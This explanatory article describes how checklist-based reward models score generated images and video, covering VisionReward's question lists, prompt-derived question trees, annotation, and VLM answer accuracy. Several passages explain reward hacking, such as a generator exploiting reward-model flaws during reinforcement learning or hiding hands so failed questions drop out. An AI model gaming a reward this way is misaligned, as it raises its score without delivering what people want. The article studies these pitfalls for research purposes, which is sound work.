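# Reward models that score images and video by answering checklists of questions

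## What a visual reward model does, and how scoring by questions differs

A visual reward model takes a text prompt and the image or video that a generator made from it, and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the result. Developers need this number because human judges are slow and expensive, and training can require a score for every sample. They first used fixed measures. *FIRM-Video* (2026) names two: FID, which compares generated images with real ones in bulk, and the CLIP score, which uses a network called CLIP to measure how closely an image matches a text. Neither agreed well with human judgments, so researchers moved on to models that learn from people's choices, such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPS.

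Most of these learned models return only a score. In a smaller group, the model answers a list of small questions about the picture, mostly yes or no, and its answers raise or lower the score. The best-documented example is VisionReward, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI first posted in December 2024.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Visual reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each of which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with training on marks out of five. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs of clips from 12 text-to-video generators and also gave each clip marks from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on the comparisons predicted held-out preferences consistently better than models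 trained on the marks. The team's explanation is that people who give two clips the same mark can still see which is better.

To get from comparisons to scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. A score of 2 therefore means nothing without another score from the same model to compare it with.

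The scores usually come from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Developers add a small extra layer, the scoring head, which turns the VLM's internal representation of the prompt and picture into a single number. During training, the model scores both outputs in a pair, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when people chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. Each training step adjusts the head, and normally the VLM too, to lower the loss. This is end-to-end preference regression, in which a single network maps pixels to a score with no intermediate values that a person has named.

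*SoliReward* (2025) describes three common ways to get a score from a VLM: a linear head, special tokens that each yield the score for one aspect, and the probability the model gives to the word "yes".

However, a preference pair records only which image won, not why. The winner may be sharper, prettier and closer to the prompt all at once, and a network can fit the record by relying on whichever difference is easiest to detect. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, measured the harm this can do. They studied HPSv3, a reward model made by training a VLM called Qwen2.5-VL-7B on more than a million preference pairs. The training made the model better at predicting what people like but worse at recognizing what is in a picture. On ImageRewardDB, a set of human comparisons, HPSv3 picks the preferred image 66.8% of the time, against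 56.6% for the original VLM. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell apart captions that put the same things in different arrangements, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 66.9%.

The same team tried a gentler method on a smaller VLM. They dropped the scoring head and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the probability that the VLM answers "Yes" to "Is this a good image of [prompt]?" The model kept most of its visual understanding, but this one-question checklist was about two percentage points less accurate than the scoring head at predicting preferences.

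### Three uses of a reward

The mildest use of a reward model is choosing the best of N samples, because it leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes N outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses its video reward model this way.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the generator itself. The reward model picks a winner and a loser from finished samples for the same prompt. Training then pushes the generator towards the winner and away from the loser, relative to a frozen copy of the original generator. For one such run, *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) generated four clips for each of roughly 22,000 prompts and obtained about 9,400 usable pairs. DPO needs no reward model if people choose the winners and losers directly.

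In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the generator's outputs throughout training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the generator make a group of images for one prompt, then compares each image's reward with the group's average. It updates the generator to make the above-average images more likely and the others less likely, and the updated generator makes a new group.

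The three uses differ greatly in how robust the reward model must be. Best-of-N selection can only choose among outputs the generator would have made anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which can then produce new kinds of outputs, including some that the reward model scores wrongly. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, training can then exploit those flaws. This is called reward hacking, where the generator raises its reward in ways that do not improve what people want. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. When *Flow-GRPO* removed that penalty, with PickScore as the reward, image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed.

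### Answers first, then a weighted sum

A question-based reward model splits the work into two stages. First a VLM looks at the output and answers n explicit questions, the checklist. Write x_i = 1 if the answer to question i is yes and x_i = 0 if it is no. Then simple arithmetic turns the answers into the score:

R = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n = Σ w_i x_i.

The weight w_i is the number of points that a "yes" to question i adds. VisionReward has about sixty questions each for images and video clips, and its weights come from human preference pairs.

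Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with two clips for the prompt "A child is eating pizza" and three of the method's questions, which are roughly whether the motion is dynamic, whether the movement is realistic, and whether the clip is free of problems with smoothness. Suppose these questions have the invented weights 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. If the first clip is lively and smooth but the child's arm bends unnaturally, the answers are yes, no, yes, and the clip scores 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. If the child in the second clip hardly moves, but does so realistically and smoothly, the answers are no, yes, yes, and the clip scores 1.1 + 0.7 = 1.8. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap of 0.7 into a prediction that about 67% of people would choose the second clip.

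What has changed is that someone who disagrees with the ranking now has something definite to disagree with. The second clip leads because realism earned it 1.1 points and stillness cost it 0.4; smoothness played no part, since both clips passed. A critic can look at the first clip and dispute the answer about the arm. Or the critic can accept all six answers and say that 1.1 is too much for realism. (The first posted version of VisionReward counted a "no" as −1. With the same weights this doubles every gap between two clips and leaves their order alone.)

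Some models of this kind don't learn their weights. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a language model writes a new checklist for each prompt, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers, so every question has the same weight. Some models also allow a third answer. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge answers checklist questions during reinforcement learning and can reply "irrelevant" when a question does not apply to the image.

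### Two designs that look similar

Some reward models directly output a separate score for each of several dimensions. *VideoScore* (2024) was trained on human ratings of 37,600 clips and returns five scores, which *Sci-VBench* (2026) lists as visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamic degree, text-to-video alignment and factual consistency. VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues trained on their 182,000 pairs, returns three. A user learns more from five scores than from one, but the network still outputs each one directly, with no recorded finding to explain why a video scored, say, 2.1 for factual consistency.

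Liu and colleagues point out that in the usual design, a score labeled "visual quality" can change with the prompt even when the clip stays the same. They fixed this in VideoReward by computing visual and motion quality after the network has processed the clip but before it processes the prompt. VisionReward also scores separate dimensions, such as stability and physics, but each score is a weighted sum of the answers to that dimension's questions, so a reader can see how much each answer contributed.

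Other models write a rationale before they score. VideoScore2 produces a few hundred words of analysis and then marks from 1 to 5 for visual quality, text alignment and physical or common-sense consistency. No rule makes the marks follow from the text. To prepare the training data, He and colleagues used Claude-4-Sonnet to expand annotators' short comments into full rationales. Where a rationale and the final mark were a point apart, GPT-5-mini edited the wording to fit the mark, for instance by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) loosen the link between reasoning and score deliberately. Their model, DeScore, writes its reasoning and then passes everything to a scoring head, but during training they randomly delete the reasoning so that the head also learns to score from the clip and prompt alone. They report that this makes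 the scores more robust, but it also means that the reasoning a user reads may not be what produced the score. In a question-based model, the score depends only on the answers, so changing one answer from no to yes moves the score by exactly w_i.

Even research papers mix these designs up. A comparison table in *VideoScore2* marks VisionReward as having neither multiple dimensions nor a rationale. Marking it as having no rationale is fair if a rationale has to be prose, but marking it as lacking multiple dimensions seems wrong, because its checklist sorts its video questions under nine dimensions.

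### From checking prompts to predicting preferences

Scoring pictures by questions began as a way to test whether an image matches its prompt. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write questions and their correct answers from the prompt. "A photo of three dogs" yields "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second language model checks the questions against the prompt and removes doubtful ones. A visual question-answering model then answers the rest from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. This score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.33 for the CLIP score. But TIFA weights every question equally and doesn't use human preferences, so a drab, blurry picture of three dogs can get full marks.

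Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, thought the problem was splitting prompts into questions. Given the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", one such method produced the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?", which don't specify who is doing what. Their measure, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question, "Does this figure show [prompt]?", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It did better than the question-splitting methods on hard matching tests, but it doesn't provide a list of findings to explain a low score.

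VisionReward returned to the checklist and combined it with learning from preference pairs. Its questions go well beyond the prompt to cover flaws such as malformed hands, coarse detail and implausible motion, and it learns how much weight to give each question from human choices. In the March 2026 AAAI proceedings, Xu and colleagues contrast this approach with the "black-box scoring without interpretability" of earlier reward models and the unexpected biases that may come with it.

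Scoring by questions is meant to make a reward model easier to interpret and control, but there are good reasons to expect it to lose some accuracy. A property that no question covers cannot affect the score. Yes-or-no answers discard degree unless further questions recover it. A plain sum of the answers cannot make a bad hand matter more in a portrait than in a crowd scene. An end-to-end network can in principle learn all of this from preference pairs, but it can also learn shortcuts, and it leaves a developer who wants more motion or fewer deformed hands with no particular number to change. The size of the loss in practice depends first on whether the questions cover what people care about.

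## Where the questions come from

A developer can write one list of questions in advance and use it for every image or clip, or have a language model write a new list from each prompt. The fixed list works best for faults that would spoil almost any picture, such as blur or a badly drawn hand, and the prompt-based list for whatever the user asked for, such as a red car or three dogs.

### VisionReward's fixed list

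For VisionReward, Xu and colleagues wrote 61 questions for images and 64 for video. They grouped the questions into broad dimensions and split these into sub-dimensions, each covering one property, such as clarity or the brightness of the colors. The image questions have 5 dimensions and 18 sub-dimensions, and the video questions have 9 dimensions and 20 sub-dimensions.

| Dimension | Image questions | Video questions | What the questions cover |
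|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 | 4 | match with the prompt |
| Composition | 13 | 2 | for images: symmetry, main subject, richness, background |
| Quality | 14 | 14 | clarity, color, lighting |
| Fidelity | 25 | 9 | detail; for images, bodies, faces and hands; for video, realistic movement and lettering |
| Safety and emotion | 8 | 4 | harmful content; for images, also mood |
| Stability | none | 12 | smooth movement, focus, steady camera and picture quality |
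| Dynamic | none | 8 | how much the objects and the camera move |
| Physics | none | 4 | obedience to physical laws |
| Preservation | none | 7 | whether objects have the right shape and keep it |
| Total | 61 | 64 | |

(One image question, "Is there lighting and shadow?", appears under two sub-dimensions, so only 60 are distinct.)

The weights determine how much a topic matters, not the number of questions about it. Fifteen of the image questions are about bodies, faces and hands, and only one is about the whole prompt, "Does the image show [prompt]?", which the team uses VQAScore to answer. So even a fixed list refers to the prompt, but only as a whole. If the prompt asks for a red car and a white dog, no question is specifically about the dog.

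For each sub-dimension, the annotators picked an option from an ordered scale rather than answering these questions one by one. The team then turned each scale into graded yes-or-no questions. The clarity scale has five options, so it can be cut in four places, and each cut became a question. The answer for an image is "yes" if the annotator chose an option above the cut.

| Annotator's choice | Very clear? | Clear? | Avoids being blurry? | Avoids being completely blurry? |
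|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary | no | no | yes | yes |
| Blurry | no | no | no | yes |
| Completely blurry | no | no | no | no |

Each step up the scale changes one answer, so each step can have its own weight. The model can give many points for not being blurry and very few for being very clear rather than clear. With a single rating from 1 to 5 and one weight, every step would count the same. Graded questions capture much of the difference in degree that a single yes-or-no question misses, though two images that both count as very clear still score the same on clarity.

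### The pictures and the people who labeled them

The 48,000 images come in equal parts from three existing collections, ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2. For video, Xu and colleagues started from VidProM, a large collection of text-to-video prompts. They filtered out prompts that were too similar or had too little content, cleaned up the wording with ChatGPT, and kept 10,000. Three models, CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora, generated 10,000 clips each. Another 3,000 clips are real footage from the Panda-70M dataset, for a total of 33,000 clips.

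The team reports about 3 million yes-or-no labels for the images and 2 million for the clips. One choice on the clarity scale yields four labels, so with 18 or 20 sub-dimensions per item, the annotators must have made roughly 1.5 million choices. Most pictures are ordinary in most respects, so the answers to many questions are mostly "yes" or mostly "no". For training, the team discarded the excess to get about as many "yes" as "no" examples for each question. That left 97,680 questions about images and 89,473 about clips, less than 4% of the total.

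A specialist company supplied the annotators. Xu and colleagues trained them, selected the ones who qualified, and inspected their work. A written guide defined each judgment and gave more than ten examples of it. The annotators agreed on about 89% of the yes-or-no labels for both images and video.

The 89% agreement is hard to judge. If one annotator calls an image clear and another calls it ordinary, they still agree on three of the four clarity questions. Agreement also tends to be higher when most answers to a question are the same. If 90% of the answers are "yes", two people who answered at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. The figure does suggest that the guide worked, but it is weak evidence about any single question. Agreement could be much lower on "Are the colors beautiful?" than on "Are there human hands in the image?".

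### Questions written from the prompt

TIFA had already used a language model to write questions from prompts. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found several faults in such lists of questions. Some questions combine two facts. If the answer to "is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle may be missing or may just be the wrong color. Some questions repeat each other, so one part of the prompt counts twice. Others make no sense given an earlier answer. A model may answer "no" when asked whether there is a motorcycle and then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle is blue.

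Davidsonian Scene Graph, named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, uses a language model to write the questions in three steps. The model first breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that a picture can make true or false. Each is about an object, an attribute of an object, a relation between objects, or a feature of the whole picture, such as its style. The model then rewrites each statement as a yes-or-no question. Finally, it records which questions depend on which others. A question about an attribute depends on the question about its object, so if the object is missing, the answer to the attribute question is automatically "no".

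Suppose the generator is given their prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" and draws a blue bicycle in front of the correct doors. The questions for this prompt form a small tree with two roots, the motorcycle and the doors. The third column below shows what an error-prone model might answer if it were asked each question separately.

| Question | Depends on | Asked separately | With the dependency rule |
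|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a motorcycle? | nothing | no | no |
| 2. Are there doors? | nothing | yes | yes |
| 3. Is the motorcycle blue? | 1 | yes | no |
| 4. Is the paint on the doors chipped? | 2 | yes | yes |
| 5. Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? | 1 and 2 | yes | no |

Asking the questions separately gives a score of 4 out of 5, which is high for a picture without a motorcycle. Applying the rule gives 2 out of 5. A middle option is to drop questions 3 and 5, which gives 2 out of 3.

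Cho and colleagues had experts check the questions for 30 prompts. They found that 96.5% of the questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% for TIFA, and that 97.5% were not duplicates, compared with 65.4%. When the model PaLI answered the questions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of how well the image matched the prompt, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's questions. When InstructBLIP answered them instead, TIFA's correlation was slightly higher, so better questions don't guarantee closer agreement with human ratings.

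The dependency rule made almost no difference to that correlation, which was 0.571 with the rule and 0.570 without it. But it raised the agreement between PaLI and people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8%. Dropping the dependent questions gave 71.4% agreement. The rule is therefore mainly useful to someone who reads the individual answers to find out what went wrong, rather than someone who only wants a total.

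In training, however, the rule may matter for the total as well. *Arena-T2I Hard* trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that combined PickScore with questions written from each prompt, then trained it again without the dependency rule. A judge model compared the two versions on 1,000 new prompts, and the version without the rule won only 45.8% of the time. The paper's explanation is that when an object is missing, the generator should also lose the points for everything attached to it. Small errors in the reward can add up during training, which doesn't happen when someone scores a finished picture once.

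The score may also depend on which language model wrote the questions. The same team had GPT-5.4 rewrite the questions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for their 310 benchmark prompts. Every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. Scores from checklists written by different language models are therefore not comparable, though the ranking is fairly stable.

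### From what the prompt mentions to what it implies

A prompt about a ball falling on a pillow doesn't normally say that the pillow should give way, but people notice if the pillow stays rigid. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the tree of questions to cover such expectations in video. Its trees have three kinds of question. Object questions check that everything in the prompt appears, action questions check that the objects do what the prompt describes, and physics questions check that the action looks physically right.

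One of their prompts describes two mechanical grabbers that drop a tennis ball and a block onto two pillows. One object question is "Are there two pillows?", one action question is whether a grabber releases the ball, and one physics question is whether the pillows visibly compress on impact. Action questions usually depend on object questions, and physics questions on action questions. If any answer is "no", the system marks every question below it in the tree "no" without asking the VLM. The score is the share of "yes" answers, either overall or for one kind of question.

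To test this, Pothiraj and colleagues collected human ratings from 1 to 5 for 195 clips, which three recent generators made from 65 prompts about physical events. With GPT-5.5 answering the questions, the overall scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the overall human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 when the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly for a rating from 1 to 5. It was 0.30 for the original scene graph questions, which were designed for still images, and 0.29 for VideoScore. The lead over VideoScore is narrower by rank correlation, at 0.46 against 0.38.

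When people answered the questions in place of the VLM, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.80. Without the dependency rule it was 0.75, and with three direct marks in place of the detailed questions it was 0.68. These figures are rough because only 30 clips had human answers, but the gap between the VLM and people is large. It suggests that the questions cover most of what people care about in these clips, and that wrong answers lower the correlation more than missing questions do.

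Marking every question below a failed one "no" causes a problem here that it doesn't cause for blue motorcycles. If the grabber never lets go of the ball, the clip fails the physics questions about the fall, even though it breaks no law of physics. The annotators were told to judge physics independently of the prompt, so they could give the same clip full marks. This may be one reason why the physics score correlated at only 0.57 with the human physics marks even when people answered the questions. It therefore helps to check whether the action happened when using the physics score alone.

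The unweighted share of "yes" answers also doesn't reflect how much people care about each kind of failure. In the human marks, the overall judgment correlated at 0.85 with physics, 0.66 with action and 0.44 with objects. A tree with many object questions and few physics questions will give objects too much influence on the score and physics too little, which is an argument for weighting the questions.

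### Hands that are not in the picture

Neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to "Do the human hands avoid serious errors?" if the picture has no hands. VisionReward's image list handles this with presence questions. The answer to "Are there human hands in the image?" earns no points, but it determines whether the other hand questions count. Bodies, faces, backgrounds and lighting have presence questions too.

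Leaving questions out can favor some pictures over others. If the hand questions drop out of VisionReward's sum when a picture has no hands, that picture gets the same 0 from them as one with mangled hands, and a picture with perfect hands beats both. With the original −1 for a "no", the picture without hands would land halfway between the other two, so scoring a "no" as 0 or −1 can affect which picture wins. The video list doesn't leave out lettering in this way. "Are there any letters present?" has its own weight of 0.145, so a clip gains points just for showing some.

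When the score is the share of "yes" answers, dropping irrelevant questions can reward a generator for hiding what it draws badly. A picture that passes eight of ten questions and fails the two about hands scores 0.8. If the generator hides the hands behind a table, those two questions are dropped and the score rises to 1. *Arena-T2I Hard* avoids this by counting "irrelevant" as "no". This is fair if the prompt asked for hands kneading dough, but not if it asked for a woman in a café. Because the sensible treatment depends on the prompt, a gate can use labels of the user's intent, which *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* stores with each training prompt.

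### Red cars and beautiful cars

Some qualities remain subjective even when they are written as questions. Most people would agree on whether an image contains a red car, but they often disagree on whether it is beautiful. Cho and colleagues compared PaLI's answers with human answers by type of question, and the two matched 83.6% of the time on color but only 21.1% of the time on style. Model errors explain some of the mismatch, but people also disagreed about whether a painting was "highly detailed". Other questions required knowledge that an average rater may not have, such as what counts as the style of Studio Ghibli. Prompts from real users contain many such phrases, and on one set of these prompts the match rate was below 50%.

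Xu and colleagues ask about beauty anyway and rely on their guide and its examples to make the answers consistent. Trained annotators can then apply a shared standard, but it may reflect the preferences built into the guide. *Arena-T2I Hard* instead judges looks with PickScore, a model trained on comparisons, and uses questions for faithfulness to the prompt in its usual reward. When the team replaced PickScore with about ten questions about looks per prompt, the resulting generator did 1.7 points worse in head-to-head comparisons, and the reward took roughly ten times as much computation. The 1.7-point difference is small, given that results in the team's main comparisons varied by up to about 1.2 points between random seeds. Questions therefore seem to work passably for judging looks, but there is little reason to prefer them for this if only the total score matters.

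### Faults without a question

VisionReward's image list has fifteen questions about bodies, faces and hands, but its video list has none. If a child in a clip has six fingers, the fault can lower the score only through general questions, such as whether the shape of "the object" is accurate or whether the details are rough. Only the video list has questions about lettering, so garbled writing on a shop sign may not lower an image's score unless the prompt mentioned the sign. These gaps are easy to see when the two lists are compared, but a gap in both lists is harder to notice because none of the answers reveal it.

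Lists written from the prompt have a different gap, because they check for what the user requested but not for unwanted additions. For example, an image can include everything in the prompt but also show a third arm. Pothiraj and colleagues told their annotators to penalize extra objects and actions, but acknowledge that their questions cover only what the prompt entails. They tried to widen the coverage by showing the question-writing model a real video of the scene. The model then wrote questions about irrelevant details of that video, and the correlation with human scores dropped from 0.48 to 0.42.

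A fixed list of questions misses the details of the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested this by replacing the questions written from each prompt with 15 general ones, such as whether the key objects are present. The generator trained on the general questions did 3.4 points worse than the one trained on the specific questions. The general list was short and covered only faithfulness to the prompt, so the result isn't evidence against using a fixed list to check for blur or bad anatomy. If anything, it supports using both, with a fixed list for faults that can appear whatever the prompt and a list written from the prompt for the user's requests.

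Adding questions helps up to a point. Xu and colleagues found that VisionReward predicted preferences better as they added more questions, but someone still has to think of them. Other teams have looked for more systematic ways to get criteria. FIRM-Video builds a separate checklist for each dimension of quality, and AutoRubric-T2I learns criteria from preference data.

### Crowded scenes

A prompt that asks for more things gives the generator more chances to fail. *Arena-T2I Hard* drew 10,000 prompts from real users; the median prompt led to 17 questions about faithfulness, and the longest list had 70. If a generator meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet every requirement for 77% of prompts with 5 questions, 21% with 30, and about 3% with 70. The average share of "yes" answers is 95% at every length, so a longer list doesn't in itself lower a score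 based on that share. But each failure takes less off the score as the list grows, from a fifth with 5 questions to a seventieth with 70.

The dependency rule can reverse this. In one of the 10,000 prompts, 52 questions depended directly on a single other question. If the generator leaves out the object that question is about, they all fail, and one mistake removes most of the score. That is reasonable if the object is the subject of the picture, but less so if the user merely described it at length.

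With a fixed list, each question becomes harder to pass when there is more in the image. "Does the human body in the image avoid obvious errors?" covers one body in a portrait and twenty in a street scene. If each body independently has a 95% chance of being free of obvious errors, the portrait passes 95% of the time and the street scene 36% of the time.

Much of this cancels out when a reward model compares two outputs for the same prompt, since both are scored on the same questions, but it doesn't when someone compares scores across prompts. The best generator on *Arena-T2I Hard*, a version of Gemini 3 Pro, satisfied 85.5% of the requirements in prompts of about 430 words. It satisfied 97% on an older benchmark with prompts of about 70 words. A longer list alone would not lower the share of "yes" answers, so the individual requirements must have been harder to meet, either because the scenes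 were crowded or because the team had deliberately picked difficult prompts.

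## How reliably the model answers the questions

Even a checklist that covers everything people care about gives an inaccurate score if the VLM answers its questions wrongly. The size of the error depends on how often the answers are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong together.

### Training the answering model

VisionReward uses CogVLM2 to answer questions about images and CogVLM2-Video for questions about videos. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both VLMs to answer "yes" or "no", using the balanced sets of 97,680 image questions and 89,473 video questions.

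Balancing the "yes" and "no" examples for each question prevents the model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. If 95% of images are not completely blurry, a model can get 95% on that question by always answering "yes". With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, it would get only 50%. But balancing also means discarding examples. On average, each training image comes with only two or three of the roughly 60 questions, and each question has about 1,600 examples for images and 1,400 for video. Questions with a very rare answer must have far fewer, because the number of rare examples limits how many common ones the team can keep.

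Training lasted only 1,500 steps of 64 examples each, or about one pass through either set, and took 32 GPU-hours for video. The training clips last up to six seconds at four frames per second, so the model gets at most 24 frames per clip. A flicker or jerk that happens entirely between two frames does not appear in its input.

### Accuracy by dimension

Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,364 questions about images and 1,308 about video clips. They merged neighboring levels of each scale, which makes the test easier than the full checklist. The other models in the table are general VLMs from 2024, so the comparison does not cover later models. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

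| Dimension | CogVLM2 before training | GPT-4o | Gemini | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: composition | 65.8 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| Image: quality | 67.1 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
| Image: fidelity | 53.1 | 61.9 | 59.7 | 80.9 |
| Image: safety | 74.7 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| Video: stability | 49.3 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Video: dynamic | 57.1 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| Video: physics | 51.2 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 68.1 |
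| Video: preservation | 47.8 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 72.0 |

Before training, CogVLM2 performed at about chance level on three of the four video dimensions. Training improved results on every dimension, and VisionReward beat the general models on all of them. Part of that lead probably comes from learning the annotators' conventions. GPT-4o wasn't trained on their labels, so it had less information about where they drew the line between "ordinary" and "clear".

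The annotators agreed on about 89% of the labels. If they made their mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 6% of the time, and even a perfect model would match a single annotator's labels only about 94% of the time. VisionReward's 79% to 84% on images is somewhat below that, and its 65% on video stability is far below. The comparison is loose because the 89% is for the full checklist rather than this merged test.

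### Newer models and newer clips

More recent VLMs still find video hard. In June 2026, Pothiraj and colleagues compared the answers of two VLMs with human answers to 444 questions about 30 generated clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 87.6% of the questions about objects, 59.5% of those about actions and 61.5% of those about physics. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, at 88.4%, 63.4% and 64.6%. (The paper's text calls accuracy on actions high, but its own figures put actions slightly below physics.)

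These results aren't directly comparable to VisionReward's 68.1% for physics, because the questions are different and the clips come from much better generators, whose mistakes are likely to be subtler. But these results do show that switching to a newer general-purpose VLM is not a simple fix. A higher frame rate doesn't seem to be enough either. Gemini processed 24 frames per second and GPT-5.5 only 8, yet Gemini was slightly less accurate, though the two models differ in many other ways.

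Pothiraj and colleagues found that the VLMs often failed on rapid actions and complex interactions. In one clip, a piece of burning paper shoots smoke out sideways, but one VLM described the smoke as rising with a slight sideways drift, as smoke normally does. The team suspects that the model sometimes answers from general knowledge instead of from what the video shows. They also saw a "yes-bias", a tendency to answer "yes" by default. Because their questions are written so that a correct video gets "yes" every time, this bias inflates the score.

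Upgrading the VLM helped, but unevenly. The 0.48 correlation with human ratings came with GPT-5.5, and it was 0.43 with both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

### From 100% to 26%

Averages by dimension hide a much wider spread between individual questions. Xu and colleagues tested the full checklist on another 1,209 images and 1,000 clips. The average accuracy over all the questions works out at about 75% for images and 74% for video, with these extremes among them:

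| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Does the video content contain no extremely harmful material? | 100% |
| Is the image not empty? | 99.67% |
| Is there a human face in the image? | 96.20% |
| Is it very clear? (video) | 52.1% |
| Does it fully comply with the laws of physics? (video) | 36.6% |
| Are the human hands essentially correct? (image) | 25.84% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the test clips probably contained nothing extremely harmful, in which case a model could get that score by always answering "yes".

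The model's accuracy is below 50%, worse than a coin toss, on six questions, two about images and four about video. A likely explanation is that the training data were balanced and the test data were not, though this is an inference and Xu and colleagues don't report it. For example, a model that correctly answers "yes" for 90% of the clips that fully comply with physics, but correctly answers "no" for only 30% of the clips that don't, would be 60% accurate on a balanced set. If only 10% of the test clips fully complied, its accuracy would fall to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%, because the test would contain many more of the clips it tends to get wrong.

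The hand questions also point to too many "yes" answers. Accuracy is 26% on whether the hands are essentially correct, 38% on whether they avoid obvious errors and 77% on whether they avoid serious errors. A model that nearly always answered "yes" to all three would get these results if 26%, 38% and 77% of the hands met those standards. A model that always answered "no" could not get them, because 74% of the hands would have to be essentially correct while only 62% avoided obvious errors. Balancing the examples can't fully explain the "yes" answers, because the team also balanced them for "Are the human hands perfect?" Accuracy on that question is 90%, which suggests mostly "no" answers, since perfect hands are presumably rare.

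### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Graded questions also allow a check that needs no human labels. A model that answers yes when asked whether an image is very clear should also answer yes when asked whether it is clear, and no when asked whether it is blurry. Xu and colleagues found that VisionReward's answers about the same property were compatible in this way more than 97% of the time in seven of the eight dimensions, and 88.2% of the time for physics.

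Consistency matters because incompatible answers would make the score hard to interpret, but it is weak evidence that the answers are correct. A model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly consistent. On the video dimension "dynamic", VisionReward's answers were consistent 99.9% of the time, but only 75.4% were correct.

High consistency can even make mistakes cluster. Suppose an annotator calls an image blurry, so the correct answers to the four clarity questions are no, no, no, yes. If the model treats the image as clear, it answers no, yes, yes, yes. These answers are consistent with each other, but a single misjudgment has made two of them wrong.

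### How errors weaken the score

Suppose clip A deserves a "yes" on some question and clip B deserves a "no". Let e be the chance of a wrong answer, and assume for now that it's the same for both clips. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, A gets 1 − e on average and B gets e. The expected difference is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e,

instead of the 1 it would be with perfect answers. If e = 0.3, the expected difference is 0.4, so only 40% of the signal is left. A question worth 1.1 points then separates the clips by just 0.44 points on average. At e = 0.5 the signal is gone, and beyond that the question favors the wrong clip.

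A model can answer most questions correctly and still preserve little of the signal. If errors were equally likely in both directions, VisionReward's 75.4% accuracy on "dynamic" would preserve about 51% of the signal, its 68.1% on physics about 36%, and its 64.8% on stability about 30%.

If errors shrank the expected gap between two clips by the same proportion on every question, the clips' expected ranking would stay the same. But the model answers the stability questions less accurately than the motion questions, so with fixed weights, a difference in stability would count for less than intended compared with a difference in motion.

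Errors are often more likely in one direction than the other. The expected difference is the share of true "yes" cases that get a "yes" minus the share of true "no" cases that get a "yes". In the invented physics example, that is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so a question with 36% accuracy can still keep 20% of its signal, in the right direction. The real data are compatible with this, since answers to the question about full compliance with physics have a rank correlation of 0.25 with human preference despite 36.6% accuracy. For the question about "essentially correct" hands, the correlation is only 0.06. A model that always answers "yes" can get 100% on a test where every correct answer is "yes", but its answers don't help a user judge which clip is better.

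### Why more questions only help with some errors

These are averages over many pairs. In any one comparison, the answers can also go wrong by chance. With e = 0.3, a single question on which A is truly better gives three possible results:

- both answers are right, and A gets the point (49%)
- one is wrong, and the clips tie (42%)
- both are wrong, and B gets the point (9%)

If A is better on ten such questions with equal weights, and the errors are independent, A scores higher 95% of the time. A long checklist can work even when the VLM is mediocre at each question, mainly because wrong answers in one direction mostly cancel those in the other.

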